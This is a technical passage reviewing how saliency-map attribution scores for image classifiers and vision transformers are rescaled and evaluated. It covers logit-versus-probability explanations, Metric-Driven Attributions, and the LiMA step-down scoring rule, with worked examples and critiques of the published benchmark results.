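The second is the factor in the rule, so if a raw score is a region's evidence in log-odds, the new score is approximately the region's gain in log-probability. The approximation is rough for large steps. With raw scores of 2, the rule gives 1.96, 1.76, 1.00, 0.24 and 0.04. These are all above the actual gains in the table because the rule uses the factor's value at the start of each step, where it is largest.

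This reading also explains why the rule doesn't match the gains in probability. The gains are small both when the class is very unlikely and when it is nearly certain, but the rule shrinks scores only when the class is nearly certain.

Some researchers use log-probability directly. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing what led an AI agent to a particular action, includes a deliberately simple baseline that reveals the components of the agent's record one at a time and scores each by the gain in the action's log-probability. This scale has its own bias, since a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

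The factor $1-p$ has proved harmful in a related problem, finding the training documents behind a language model's answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents were the right ones. Standard methods compare gradients of the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, which equal $1-p$ times the gradients of the negative log-odds. A word that the model predicts confidently therefore gets almost no weight, even if it is the word that states the fact.

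In one test with misleading documents mixed in, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the correct documents with the factor and 35% without it. Also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share to 100%. Because the correct documents were known, the test shows that shrinking scores by $1-p$ hid relevant evidence. It is not direct evidence about pixels, and $p$ here is the model's confidence in a word of a training document, not a probability that accumulates as regions appear.

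### Explaining probabilities or pre-softmax scores

Explaining the pre-softmax scores, or logits, which don't saturate, would avoid any levelling-off that the softmax causes. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits, but there are also strong arguments against using them.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, start from the fact that adding the same amount $t$ to every logit $z_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged:

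$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+t}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The amount $t$ can vary with the image, as long as it is the same for every class. Two models can therefore make identical predictions on every image but have very different logit gradients. Similarly, a pixel that raises all the logits equally has no influence on the classification, but a map based on one logit may score it highly.

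They also argue that because the usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, the gradient of that probability captures an input's whole effect on the loss. The gradient of a single logit doesn't, because the loss also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added up the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The predictions stayed the same, but Grad-CAM maps based on the logits now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The maps based on probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

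The demonstration shows that a logit map can be wrong without any sign of it in the model's behaviour. This matters for rescaling because no test based on the probability curve could tell the altered network from the original. The demonstration uses only a few pictures and a deliberately altered network, so it doesn't show that ordinary logit maps are wrong by much.

Probabilities have the opposite weakness. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, works out how the two kinds of Grad-CAM map are related. If $E_k$ is the logit map for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the probability map for class $c$ is

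$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The subtraction removes regions that support another class equally well. In a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability map doesn't. As $p_c$ approaches 1, however, all the other $p_k$ approach zero and the probability map fades. On a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map didn't.

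Scaling the map for display should remove the fading. The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-p_c$, so the formula equals $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the difference between $E_c$ and a weighted average of the other classes' maps. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which causes the fading, is the same for every pixel. The axolotl map probably failed because the gradients were too small for the computer to represent accurately.

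Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability instead. When ResNet-18 was shown only what the map highlights, it lost 18.7% of its confidence on average, compared with 30.2% for logits and 32.6% for probabilities. But the maps also highlighted more of the image, scoring about 39, compared with 28 and 29 for the other two, and a broader map preserves confidence more easily. Cai notes that a sham method that highlights everything except one pixel scores almost perfectly on the confidence measure. The sum also contains a raw logit, so the alteration to VGG19 would distort it too.

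Newer work hasn't settled on one side:

- *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) switched its image explanations from probabilities to logits. The difference between insertion and deletion scores got worse in all nine settings, by 0.13 on average, but the ranking of methods stayed the same. If those tests measure probabilities, as they usually do, they favour maps that explain probabilities.
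- *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a change in probability among the layers of a transformer so that the parts add up exactly. It rejects logit methods for this purpose because the softmax is too nonlinear for contributions to a logit to serve as contributions to a probability.
- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits and accepts a cost, namely that it misses components of a language model that work by suppressing an answer.
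- *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses both. It tests its explanations on probabilities but computes them from the logit minus the average of all logits, which cancels any shared shift.

Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities except with methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at a single point, where saturation can wipe out the signal. Methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline image avoid this problem because the path passes through the part where the probability changes steeply. The insertion curve also follows such a path, so by this reasoning probabilities suit it well if the scores are meant to explain changes in probability.

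If the scores are meant to measure evidence, log-odds are the better choice. Adding the same amount to every class's logit changes neither log-odds nor probabilities, but log-odds also don't saturate. In the two-class example, they correctly give all five regions the same score. With log-odds, there is no reason to make scores shrink as the class becomes certain.

However, log-odds change very quickly near probabilities of 0 and 1. In the five-region example, the probability starts at exactly 0 and ends at exactly 1, so the first and last regions would get infinite scores. Even without such extremes, a rise from 0.9999 to 0.999999 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.99, so a tiny error in a near-certain probability can become a large error in a score.

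## Fitting scores to the probability curve: Metric-Driven Attributions

The scaling rule $r_i(1-P_{i-1})$ uses the height of the probability curve but not how far each region moves it. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), which Walker and colleagues published in 2025, takes the scores from the steps of the curve, after adjusting the curve so that its steps never grow. MDA first searches for an order that does well on the insertion and deletion tests, rather than using the order of an existing map, and then computes scores that preserve this order.

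MDA is for vision transformers, which divide an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels or 49 patches of 32×32. MDA computes one score per patch and enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image.

### Searching for the order

The search has two parts, one for each test:

1. Start from a blurred copy of the image. Restore each candidate patch on its own, run the model, and keep the patch that gives the highest class probability.
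2. Repeat with the kept patches in place, until the probability reaches 90% of its value on the full image. These patches form the top of the order.
3. Start again from a black image. From the remaining patches, add the one that gives the *lowest* class probability, and repeat until none are left.
4. Reverse this second list and attach it below the first.

Step 3 follows from how the deletion test works. After the test blanks the top $k$ patches, only the $N-k$ lowest-ranked patches remain, on a black background. Step 3 builds these images in reverse order, from the fewest patches to the most, and keeps the probability as low as it can at each size. It would be more direct to start from the full image and remove the patch whose removal lowers the probability most, but removing one patch of an elephant rarely changes the prediction, so the early choices would be nearly arbitrary.

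The 90% threshold is a compromise between the insertion and deletion tests. Walker and colleagues compared three versions on 100 images with 16-pixel patches. An order built only for insertion scored 0.888 on insertion and 0.501 on deletion, where lower is better. An order built only for deletion scored 0.710 on insertion and 0.151 on deletion, and the combined order scored 0.864 and 0.259. Evidently the patches that suffice to recover a class are often not the ones whose removal destroys it, so no single order is best for both tests.

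Both searches are greedy, meaning they take the best next patch without looking further ahead. This can fail in the toy model of Edin and colleagues, where inputs 1 and 2 together add 0.7 to the output and inputs 3 and 4 together add 0.3. No single input raises the output on its own, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the search picks input 3 first, it adds input 4 next and ends with the order 3, 4, 1, 2. The area under that insertion curve is 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

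### Averaging the two curves

An order produces both an insertion curve and a deletion curve, and one set of scores can't match both unless they agree. MDA therefore flips the deletion curve so that it rises, and takes the average:

$$\bar P_k = \frac{P_k^{\text{ins}} + (1 - P_k^{\text{del}})}{2}$$

Both curves run from 0 to 1 here, as in Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS).

Walker and colleagues justify the average as a way to keep the alignment penalty low on both tests, but it has another advantage that they don't mention. An insertion step measures what a patch adds to the patches ranked above it, and a deletion step measures what it adds to those ranked below it. So each step of the average combines a patch's marginal contributions in the chosen order and its reverse. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, averages marginal contributions over all possible orders. MDA's average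 covers two of them, at least when both curves use the same baseline.

Two orders are enough to correct the scores in the toy model. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the insertion curve is 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and the flipped deletion curve is 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0. Their average is 0, 0.35, 0.70, 0.85, 1.0, which gives inputs 1 and 2 a score of 0.35 each and inputs 3 and 4 a score of 0.15 each. Two orders are not enough for three inputs that affect the probability only when all are present, because the averaged steps are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 even though the inputs play identical roles.

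On real images the average is less tidy, because MDA uses a blurred baseline for insertion and a black one for deletion. In a case study of one image, Walker and colleagues found that each combination of test and baseline produced a different patch order.

### The closest curve with shrinking steps

The averaged curve may still have late jumps, which would put a lower-ranked patch above a higher-ranked one. MDA replaces it with the closest curve $F_0, F_1, \dots, F_N$ that has none:

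$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\left(F_i-\bar P_i\right)^2$$

subject to

$$F_{i+1}-F_i \;\le\; F_i-F_{i-1}, \qquad 0\le F_i\le 1, \qquad F_0=0,\quad F_N=1$$

The score of patch $i$, before a small correction, is the step $f_i = F_i - F_{i-1}$. The first constraint requires each step to be at most as large as the one before it, so no patch can score higher than a patch ranked above it. The scores also can't be negative. The last step goes from a value of at most 1 to exactly 1, so it is at least zero, and every earlier step is at least as large.

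This is a quadratic programme, with a squared-error objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it quickly. Statisticians call it concave regression. *On Univariate Convex Regression* (Ghosal and Sen, 2016) traces the least-squares version to Hildreth's 1954 work on production functions. A variant in *Concave regression* (2018) also fixes the curve's value at one point, much as MDA fixes it at both ends.

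The invented five-region image illustrates the fit if we use its curve in place of the averaged one. The last columns contain the correction for ties, which is explained below.

| Region | Curve | Step | Fitted curve | Fitted step | Tie factor | Final score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 0.828 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.320 | 0.20 |
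| 3 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.280 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.144 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

Only one pair of steps breaks the rule, region 2's 0.08 followed by region 3's 0.32. The fit raises the curve by 0.08 at region 2 and lowers it by 0.04 on either side, which makes both steps 0.20.

Averaging the two steps would also give 0.20 and 0.20 and leave the other regions unchanged, but the curve would be off by 0.12 at region 2, for a squared error of 0.0144, compared with 0.0096 for the fit. Ghosal and Sen point out this difference between convex or concave fitting and isotonic regression, which does average within a block. The fit achieves its lower error by also changing two scores that were already in order. Region 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.46, and region 4 rises from 0.08 to 0.12.

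The fitted scores also don't show where the fit resolved a conflict. Region 3 changed the probability four times as much as region 2, but the two now have equal scores, so a reader of the map can't distinguish them from two regions that contributed equally. Such ties are common because the fitted curve is made of straight segments, and all patches along one segment have the same step.

The smoothing sometimes helps. For the three inputs that count only together, it changes the averaged steps from 0.5, 0 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which are much closer to a third each. But it can't correct for a bad order. If the search puts the toy model's inputs in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, the averaged steps are 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35. Those are the right credits, but they rise along the order, so the closest permitted curve is a straight line and every input gets 0.25.

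### Breaking ties

Equal scores would leave the order undefined, so MDA multiplies each step by a factor that falls along the order:

$$s_i = f_i\left(1+\frac{N-i}{N}\right)$$

In the example, this separates regions 2 and 3, which end with scores of 0.320 and 0.280. The average alignment penalty rises only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.029. Both values are about half the penalty for the flat raw map or the scaling rule, which is about 0.06 in each case.

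Whether the extra term increases the penalty significantly depends on the curve, not on $N$, although Walker and colleagues write that the increase isn't significant when $N$ is large. The term is a factor that runs from $2-1/N$ down to 1, so for any number of patches the first one gets nearly twice the score of the last for the same step. More patches only make the difference between neighbours smaller. If the curve is a straight line, the factor adds an average penalty that approaches 1/18, or about 0.056, as $N$ grows. If the first few patches hold most of the score, the factor is nearly constant over them and adds little to the penalty. A much weaker factor would break ties just as well.

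In the toy model with the bad order, the factor makes the scores worse. It changes four equal scores of 0.25 to 0.44, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.25, and gives the highest scores to the inputs that matter less.

Multiplying by the factor also fails to separate patches whose fitted step is zero. This happens when the averaged curve reaches 1 before the end. All later patches then tie at zero, and the map loses the order that the deletion search found for them.

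### From sparse to dense maps

A map with $s_i$ as its scores is usually sparse, because a few patches often suffice for a high probability. Some users may prefer to see every feature the model can use. For them, MDA builds a dense map that gives each patch scoring at least $\kappa = 0.005$ a new score based on its rank:

$$s_i^{\text{dense}} = \frac{N-i}{N} \quad\text{if } s_i\ge\kappa, \qquad s_i^{\text{dense}} = s_i \quad\text{otherwise}$$

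The setting $\gamma$ blends the two maps:

$$s_i^{\gamma} = (1-\gamma)\,s_i+\gamma\,s_i^{\text{dense}}$$

The main experiments use $\gamma=0$, which gives the sparse map. At $\gamma=1$ the five regions of the example would score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Any curve that leaves all five scores above the cutoff would give the same numbers, so raising $\gamma$ gradually discards the fitted information about sizes.

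In a photograph of an elephant, the sparse map highlights mainly the tusks, while the dense map spreads over the animal. The two maps hardly differ for a small spider. Walker and colleagues conclude that the model needs all of the spider but only part of the elephant. A simpler explanation is that a small spider fills only a few patches, so the dense map has little more to cover.

On 100 images with 16-pixel patches, the difference between MAS insertion and deletion scores was 0.472 at both $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and fell to 0.235 at $\gamma=1$. With 32-pixel patches it fell only from 0.611 to 0.578. A cutoff of 0.5% selects roughly 60 of 196 patches, but a cutoff above about 5% selects almost none, so the dense map reverts to the sparse map.

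### Results that depend on the order

Walker and colleagues compared MDA with seven other methods for vision transformers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. Two rivals matter most here. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) builds masks from the model's own embeddings, applies them to the patches inside the model, and adds the masks up, weighted by the resulting probability. Bidirectional Attention (Bi-Attn) combines the model's attention weights with gradients. These are the results for ViT-base with 16-pixel patches:

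| Test | What it uses | MDA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | order | 0.856 | 0.761 (TIS) |
| Deletion (lower is better) | order | 0.232 | 0.196 (TIS) |
| Insertion minus deletion | order | 0.624 | 0.565 (TIS) |
| MAS insertion (higher is better) | order and size | 0.775 | 0.649 (Bi-Attn) |
| MAS deletion (lower is better) | order and size | 0.279 | 0.312 (Grad-CAM) |
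| MAS insertion minus deletion | order and size | 0.497 | 0.329 (Bi-Attn) |

MDA's order was far ahead on insertion, but four of the seven rivals did better on deletion. The pattern was similar with 32-pixel patches, where MDA scored 0.908 against 0.847 on insertion and 0.200 against 0.176 on deletion. Walker and colleagues attribute the weaker deletion result to the 90% threshold, which reserves the top of the order for patches that do well on insertion. That is plausible, given how well the deletion-only version scored.

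Changing $\gamma$ affected the plain tests, although it keeps the patches in the same order. With 16-pixel patches, going from $\gamma=0$ to $\gamma=1$ lowered the insertion score from 0.864 to 0.812 and worsened deletion from 0.259 to 0.350. This is probably because enlarging the map blends the scores of neighbouring patches, so the sizes of those scores can change the order of the pixels. Some of MDA's result on the plain tests may therefore come from the sizes of its scores.

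Three further tests in the paper depend mainly on order. Two come from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which masks pixels from the highest score down (positive perturbation) or from the lowest score up (negative perturbation). Both tests measure how often the model still classifies images correctly, so a good map has a low positive score and a high negative score. With 32-pixel patches, MDA scored 0.122 on the positive test, barely ahead of Bi-Attn's 0.124, and 0.789 on the negative test, clearly ahead of TIS's 0.741. The reversed deletion search orders the low-ranked patches, so given the negative test result, that part of the search seems to work.

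The last of the three, monotonicity, measures how consistently confidence rises as the test inserts features into a blurred image. It is the Spearman correlation between the insertion order and the confidence at each step. On 100 images, MDA scored 0.820 and the rivals scored between 0.770 and 0.798. The margin is small, and TIS, the best rival on insertion, came last. Once the class is nearly certain, tiny fluctuations in confidence can reorder the ranks of many steps, so the correlation probably reflects this noise as well as the quality of the insertion order.

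A later comparison in *Learn to Rank* is less favourable to MDA's order. It used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred baselines. With 16-pixel patches, MDA scored 0.611 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.156 on deletion (lower is better), behind TIS at 0.638 and 0.142. With 32-pixel patches, MDA was also behind TIS on the positive test (0.251 against 0.214, lower is better) and the negative test (0.704 against 0.718, higher is better).

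The mixture of baselines doesn't fully explain the reversal, since TIS led on insertion even with the blurred baseline alone, by 0.688 to 0.656. The choice of images probably contributes, because the original experiment used 5,000 images that the model classified with high confidence. The original protocol also blurs each image until the class probability drops below 1%, which matches the conditions of MDA's search.

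The choice of baseline is a general problem for insertion and deletion tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked several explanation methods for a vision transformer using nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. The deletion rankings changed too much from one baseline to another to be reliable, and the insertion rankings were somewhat unstable. For MDA, the choice of baseline can affect both the maps and their evaluation, because MDA uses the same tests to build its maps.

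### Results that depend on the sizes

MDA's largest gains are on MAS, and they come from both a better order and better-fitting score sizes. A method's MAS difference is lower than its plain insertion-minus-deletion difference by about the sum of its two alignment penalties. This gap is 0.624 − 0.497 = 0.127 for MDA and 0.542 − 0.329 = 0.213 for Bi-Attn. Of MDA's 0.168 lead over Bi-Attn on the MAS difference, about 0.082 therefore comes from the better order and 0.086 from the better-fitting sizes. Sizes account for much more of MDA's lead over TIS, about 0.208 of 0.267, because TIS has a good order but very spread-out scores.

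The paper lacks the experiment that would properly isolate the effect of the scores' sizes, which is to keep the order of an existing map and refit only its scores. That would be rescaling in the strict sense and would take far less compute than the search, since two probability curves of 196 steps take about 400 runs of the model.

*Learn to Rank* allows an indirect comparison with MDA because its explainer is trained only on the order-based tests, not to match its scores to the curve. On the original 5,000 images, the explainer beat MDA on insertion minus deletion (0.716 to 0.624) but lost on the MAS difference (0.471 to 0.497). MDA's fitted score sizes more than made up for its worse order on the MAS difference, though that is the measure they were fitted to.

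The sizes of MDA's scores did badly on a test they weren't fitted to. *Learn to Rank* also multiplied each pixel by its normalised score, filled in the rest from a baseline, and measured how much confidence the model lost. The average loss was 48.7% for MDA and 11.2% for TIS with 16-pixel patches. Confidence increased on 13.3% of images for MDA, compared with 45.6% for TIS. Of the seven older methods in that comparison, only Grad-CAM did worse than MDA.

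This result shows that MDA's scores aren't suitable as a mask, because the model may still need almost all of a patch that scores only 2% of the maximum. It doesn't prove that the sizes of the scores are wrong, because the test favours broad maps. A map that puts most of its score on a few patches removes most of the picture, however accurate it is.

MDA's scores also appear to be quite specific to one model. *Learn to Rank* tested maps that MDA had made for the model with 32-pixel patches on the model with 16-pixel patches. The insertion-minus-deletion difference was 24% lower than for maps made for that model, and the MAS difference was 32% lower. For the trained explainer, the losses were 9% and 11%. Some loss is expected because two models can rely on different parts of an image, but both models had learned the same task. The larger loss on MAS suggests that the sizes of the scores carry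 over less well than their order.

### Segmentation and the choice of gamma

Walker and colleagues present image segmentation as an unbiased test, because MDA doesn't optimise for it. The test treats the saliency map as a guess at the object's outline and compares it with an outline drawn by people. With 32-pixel patches, the results were:

| Map | Mean average precision | Intersection over union | F1 score |
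|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.796 | 0.702 | 0.487 |
| MDA, $\gamma$ chosen for F1 | 0.760 | 0.661 | 0.504 |
| Best rival on each measure | 0.758 | 0.653 | 0.491 |

The competing methods had to use a fixed threshold, the mean score of each map, to decide which pixels belong to the object. Walker and colleagues reasoned that $\gamma$ plays the same role as this threshold, and chose the $\gamma$ that gave MDA the best results on the three measures. This tunes MDA on the test itself, while the competing methods had no such setting to adjust. It also seems inconsistent with their statement elsewhere in the paper that MDA needs no parameter tuning.

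The segmentation result is even weaker evidence about the sizes of the scores. Any value of $\gamma$ above zero replaces part of the fitted scores with ranks, and the paper gives no segmentation result for the purely fitted map. Mean average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, so it mostly tests the order of the scores. Object outlines are also a poor reference, since a classifier may use the background.

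The same test included SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling and scored 0.648, 0.512 and 0.405. Shapley values average over orders of the patches, whereas Walker and colleagues describe SHAP, in their setting, as trying every order and keeping the one that scores best. SHAP isn't designed to find the best-scoring order, so a poor match with outlines doesn't make its credits wrong.

### Runtime

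The search tries every remaining patch at each position in the order, which takes about 19,300 runs of the model for 196 patches. Storing earlier results doesn't reduce this number, because the effect of a patch depends on which others are already visible.

MDA shortens the search with a map from Bi-Attn. At each step it tries only the first 28 patches in the map's ranking, or 14 when the grid has 49 patches. This reduces the total for 196 patches to at most about 5,500 runs. Because Bi-Attn uses attention and gradients, the standard version of MDA depends on the model's internals. Walker and colleagues show three images on which MDA gives fairly similar maps whichever method supplies the ranking, but they don't measure the effect on scores.

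On an Nvidia A40, MDA took 13.34 seconds per image with 16-pixel patches and 1.13 seconds with 32-pixel patches. Bi-Attn took 0.23 and 0.14 seconds, and TIS took 1.10 and 0.36. Walker and colleagues consider MDA's speed acceptable for studying a model offline, and changing $\gamma$ afterwards needs no further runs. With 16-pixel patches, however, MDA would take almost eight days to process the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set on one A40.

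## Lowering the score at each step: LiMA and Visual Precision Search

MDA turns the steps of a smoothed curve into scores. A simpler way to get falling scores is to give the first region a fixed score and subtract an amount for each later region that depends on how much the model's response changed. LiMA ("Less input is More faithful for Attribution"), the method in *Less is More*, does this for classifiers. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same research team, does it for object detectors. The 2024 conference version of *Less is More* did not yet have the scoring rule and returned only an ordered set of regions.

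### Choosing the order

LiMA first splits the image into regions, by default 49 superpixels (clusters of similar neighbouring pixels). It rates any set of revealed regions with a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Consistency** (weight 20): how well the network's features for the revealed regions match the target class.
- **Collaboration** (weight 5): how badly the rest of the image matches the class once those regions are gone.
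- **Confidence** (weight 0.05): how certain the model's prediction is, based on the entropy of its class probabilities.
- **Effectiveness** (weight 0.01): how different the chosen regions are from one another.

In a test on 100 images with ImageBind, a model that links images, text and sound, dropping the confidence term lowered the insertion area only from 0.735 to 0.734. Dropping the collaboration term lowered it to 0.632 and doubled the deletion area from 0.122 to 0.244.

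The search fills the order from both ends. In each round it tries all remaining regions and adds the one with the largest gain to the top of the order. It then considers the eight regions with the smallest gains and adds to the bottom the one that keeps the objective lowest for the bottom group. With 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations of the objective, compared with 1,225 for an ordinary greedy search. On ImageBind, it reduced the time per image from 32 to 20 seconds but also lowered the insertion area from 0.810 to 0.746.

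The team originally justified greedy search with a guarantee for submodular objectives, in which a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. *Less is More* no longer assumes submodularity, and *PhaseWin* (2026) shows that a keep-and-remove score can't be submodular unless each region's contribution is independent of the others.

### The scoring rule

Write $G$ for the match between the visible part of the image and the target class, $S_i$ for the first $i$ regions and $\bar S_i$ for the rest. The response combines keeping the regions and removing them:

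$$R_i = G(S_i) + \bigl(1 - G(\bar S_i)\bigr)$$

These are the consistency and collaboration terms without their weights, so the scoring rule treats keeping and removing regions equally, whereas the search gives keeping four times the weight of removing. In models such as CLIP, which links images with text, $G$ is the similarity between image features and the encoded class name, not a softmax probability. If $G$ were the class probability, $R_i$ would be twice the averaged curve that MDA fits, apart from the difference in baselines.

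The first region gets a base value $b$. Each later region gets the previous score minus the absolute change in response:

$$a_1 = b, \qquad a_i = a_{i-1} - \left|R_i - R_{i-1}\right|$$

The team justifies the rule by arguing that a ranking doesn't show how much two neighbouring regions differ in importance, and that the gaps are unlikely to be equal. If adding a region barely changes the response, they treat that region as about as important as the one before. If the response falls, the region works against the decision, and they use the absolute value of the change to measure how strongly. They expect the resulting maps to be easier for people to understand.

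The rule subtracts an absolute value at each step, so the scores never rise along the order. Without the absolute value, a region that lowered the response would score higher than the region ranked above it. The rule works for any curve, whereas the scaling rule $r_i(1-P_{i-1})$ needs a running maximum to handle dips.

*Less is More* doesn't specify how to normalise the scores for display. Chen and colleagues include a normalisation step but don't give its formula. They write that the base value, "such as 0", doesn't affect the results. With a base of 0, no score is positive, so their claim holds only if the normalisation removes any constant added to all the scores. Min-max normalisation does this by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range.

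### Why a large contribution lowers a region's score

We can illustrate the rule with the invented five-region image by using its single probability curve as the response and setting the base to 1.

| Region | $P_k$ | Marginal contribution | Score | After min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
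| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

Region 3 adds four times as much probability as region 2, but its normalised score is less than a quarter of region 2's. A region's marginal contribution determines how far its score falls below the previous region's, so a larger contribution gives the region a lower score.

Suppose region 3 had added nothing and region 4 had added region 3's 0.32 as well as its own 0.08. The normalised scores would then be 1, 0.84, 0.84, 0.04 and 0. Region 3's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.84 even though its contribution to the probability fell from 0.32 to 0.

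The normalised score can also be written as

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{\sum_{j>i} \left|R_j - R_{j-1}\right|}{\sum_{j>1} \left|R_j - R_{j-1}\right|}$$

The numerator adds up the changes after region $i$, excluding the region's own change, so the score measures how much the response still changes once the region is visible. The first region always gets 1 and the last always gets 0, whatever they contributed. When the curve never falls and ends at 1, the formula reduces to $(1-P_i)/(1-P_1)$. This is the factor from the scaling rule, shifted along by one region and without the raw scores.

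On the example, the normalised step-down scores do worse than the flat raw map on both measures that compare scores with the curve. The average alignment penalty rises from 0.06 to 0.07, and the Insertion Correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.57. Much of this decline comes from that shift of one region. If each change lowered the score of the *next* region instead, the scores would be 1, 0.50, 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02, with a penalty of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.87. Neither paper tries this variant, and one invented curve is not much evidence for it.

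The original rule makes the normalised scores almost exactly proportional to the contributions when there are many regions and each closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction is half, for example, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and both the contributions and the amount left to gain halve at each step. The rule is therefore reasonable when returns diminish smoothly, but it fails when the probability jumps late.

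When the curve dips, a region that lowered the probability can also score higher than one that raised it. On the earlier curve of 0, 0.60, 0.90, 0.50, 0.97, 1.00, the normalised scores are 1, 0.75, 0.42, 0.03 and 0. Region 3 lowered the probability by 0.40 and scores 0.42, while region 4 raised it by 0.47 and scores 0.03. The absolute value captures the size of region 3's effect, but the deduction carries over to every later region, and the map doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered the probability.

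Small fluctuations add up in the same way. Suppose an image has 49 regions, and its response rises from 0.50 to about 1 by the ninth region, then moves up or down by 0.01 at each of the remaining 40 steps. The rise accounts for 0.50 of the deductions and the fluctuations for 0.40. After normalisation, the ninth region still scores 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, and the later scores fall linearly to zero. Noise alone can therefore keep scores well above zero after the class is certain, when they are supposed to be small.

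Opposite effects can also cancel out, because the rule adds the changes from keeping and removing a region before taking the absolute value. If adding a region improves the match of the revealed part by 0.10, and removing it improves the match of the rest by 0.10, the total change is zero. The region then gets the same score as the one before it, even though both effects were sizeable.

### Insertion and deletion results

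The main experiments in *Less is More* used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each model, five per class, with missing regions set to zero. The table compares LiMA with the best other method on each test, excluding LiMA's 2024 version. Higher scores are better except for deletion. μFidelity is a form of faithfulness correlation.

| Model | Insertion: LiMA | Best rival | Deletion: LiMA | Best rival | μFidelity: LiMA | Best rival |
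|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.744 | 0.535 | 0.093 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| ImageBind | 0.746 | 0.558 | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| LanguageBind | 0.606 | 0.475 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 0.543 | 0.403 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.383 | 0.437 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.420 | 0.581 |

LiMA was far ahead on insertion and usually slightly ahead on deletion, though integrated gradients did better on deletion with ResNet-101. The insertion lead was much smaller on face recognition, at 0.585 against 0.570 on the Celeb-A dataset. The team suggests that aligned face photographs involve fewer complex interactions between regions.

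The gains were largest on images that the models misclassified, where LiMA searched for evidence supporting the correct class. On 2,000 such photographs, LiMA's insertion area for CLIP was 0.479, compared with 0.183 for the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues.

These results evaluate the order, which the scoring rule doesn't change because it comes afterwards. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* points out that an ordered search directly optimises the order that the insertion and deletion tests replay.

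μFidelity does depend on the sizes, and LiMA's lead mostly disappears on this test. On ResNet-101 it is well behind HSIC-Attribution, a method that measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output, although LiMA's insertion area is much larger (0.654 against 0.445). The order affects μFidelity too, so the scoring rule may not be to blame for the whole gap. The team also cautions that a network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs, which limits what any such correlation can show.

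### The test of the scoring rule itself

*Less is More* includes a kind of experiment that is missing for MDA, in which the order of the regions stays the same and only their scores change. The alternative scores had equal gaps between consecutive regions in the order, so they reflected only rank.

| Model | μFidelity, equal gaps | μFidelity, step-down rule |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.321 | 0.333 |
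| ImageBind | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| LanguageBind | 0.389 | 0.410 |

The step-down rule did better than ranks on all three models, by 4% to 5%. This is the most direct evidence for the rule, but it's modest. Ranks contain no information about magnitude, so they are an easy baseline to beat. The paper doesn't test the obvious alternative, each region's own marginal contribution. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the correlation, so the result can't be used to decide which normalisation to use.

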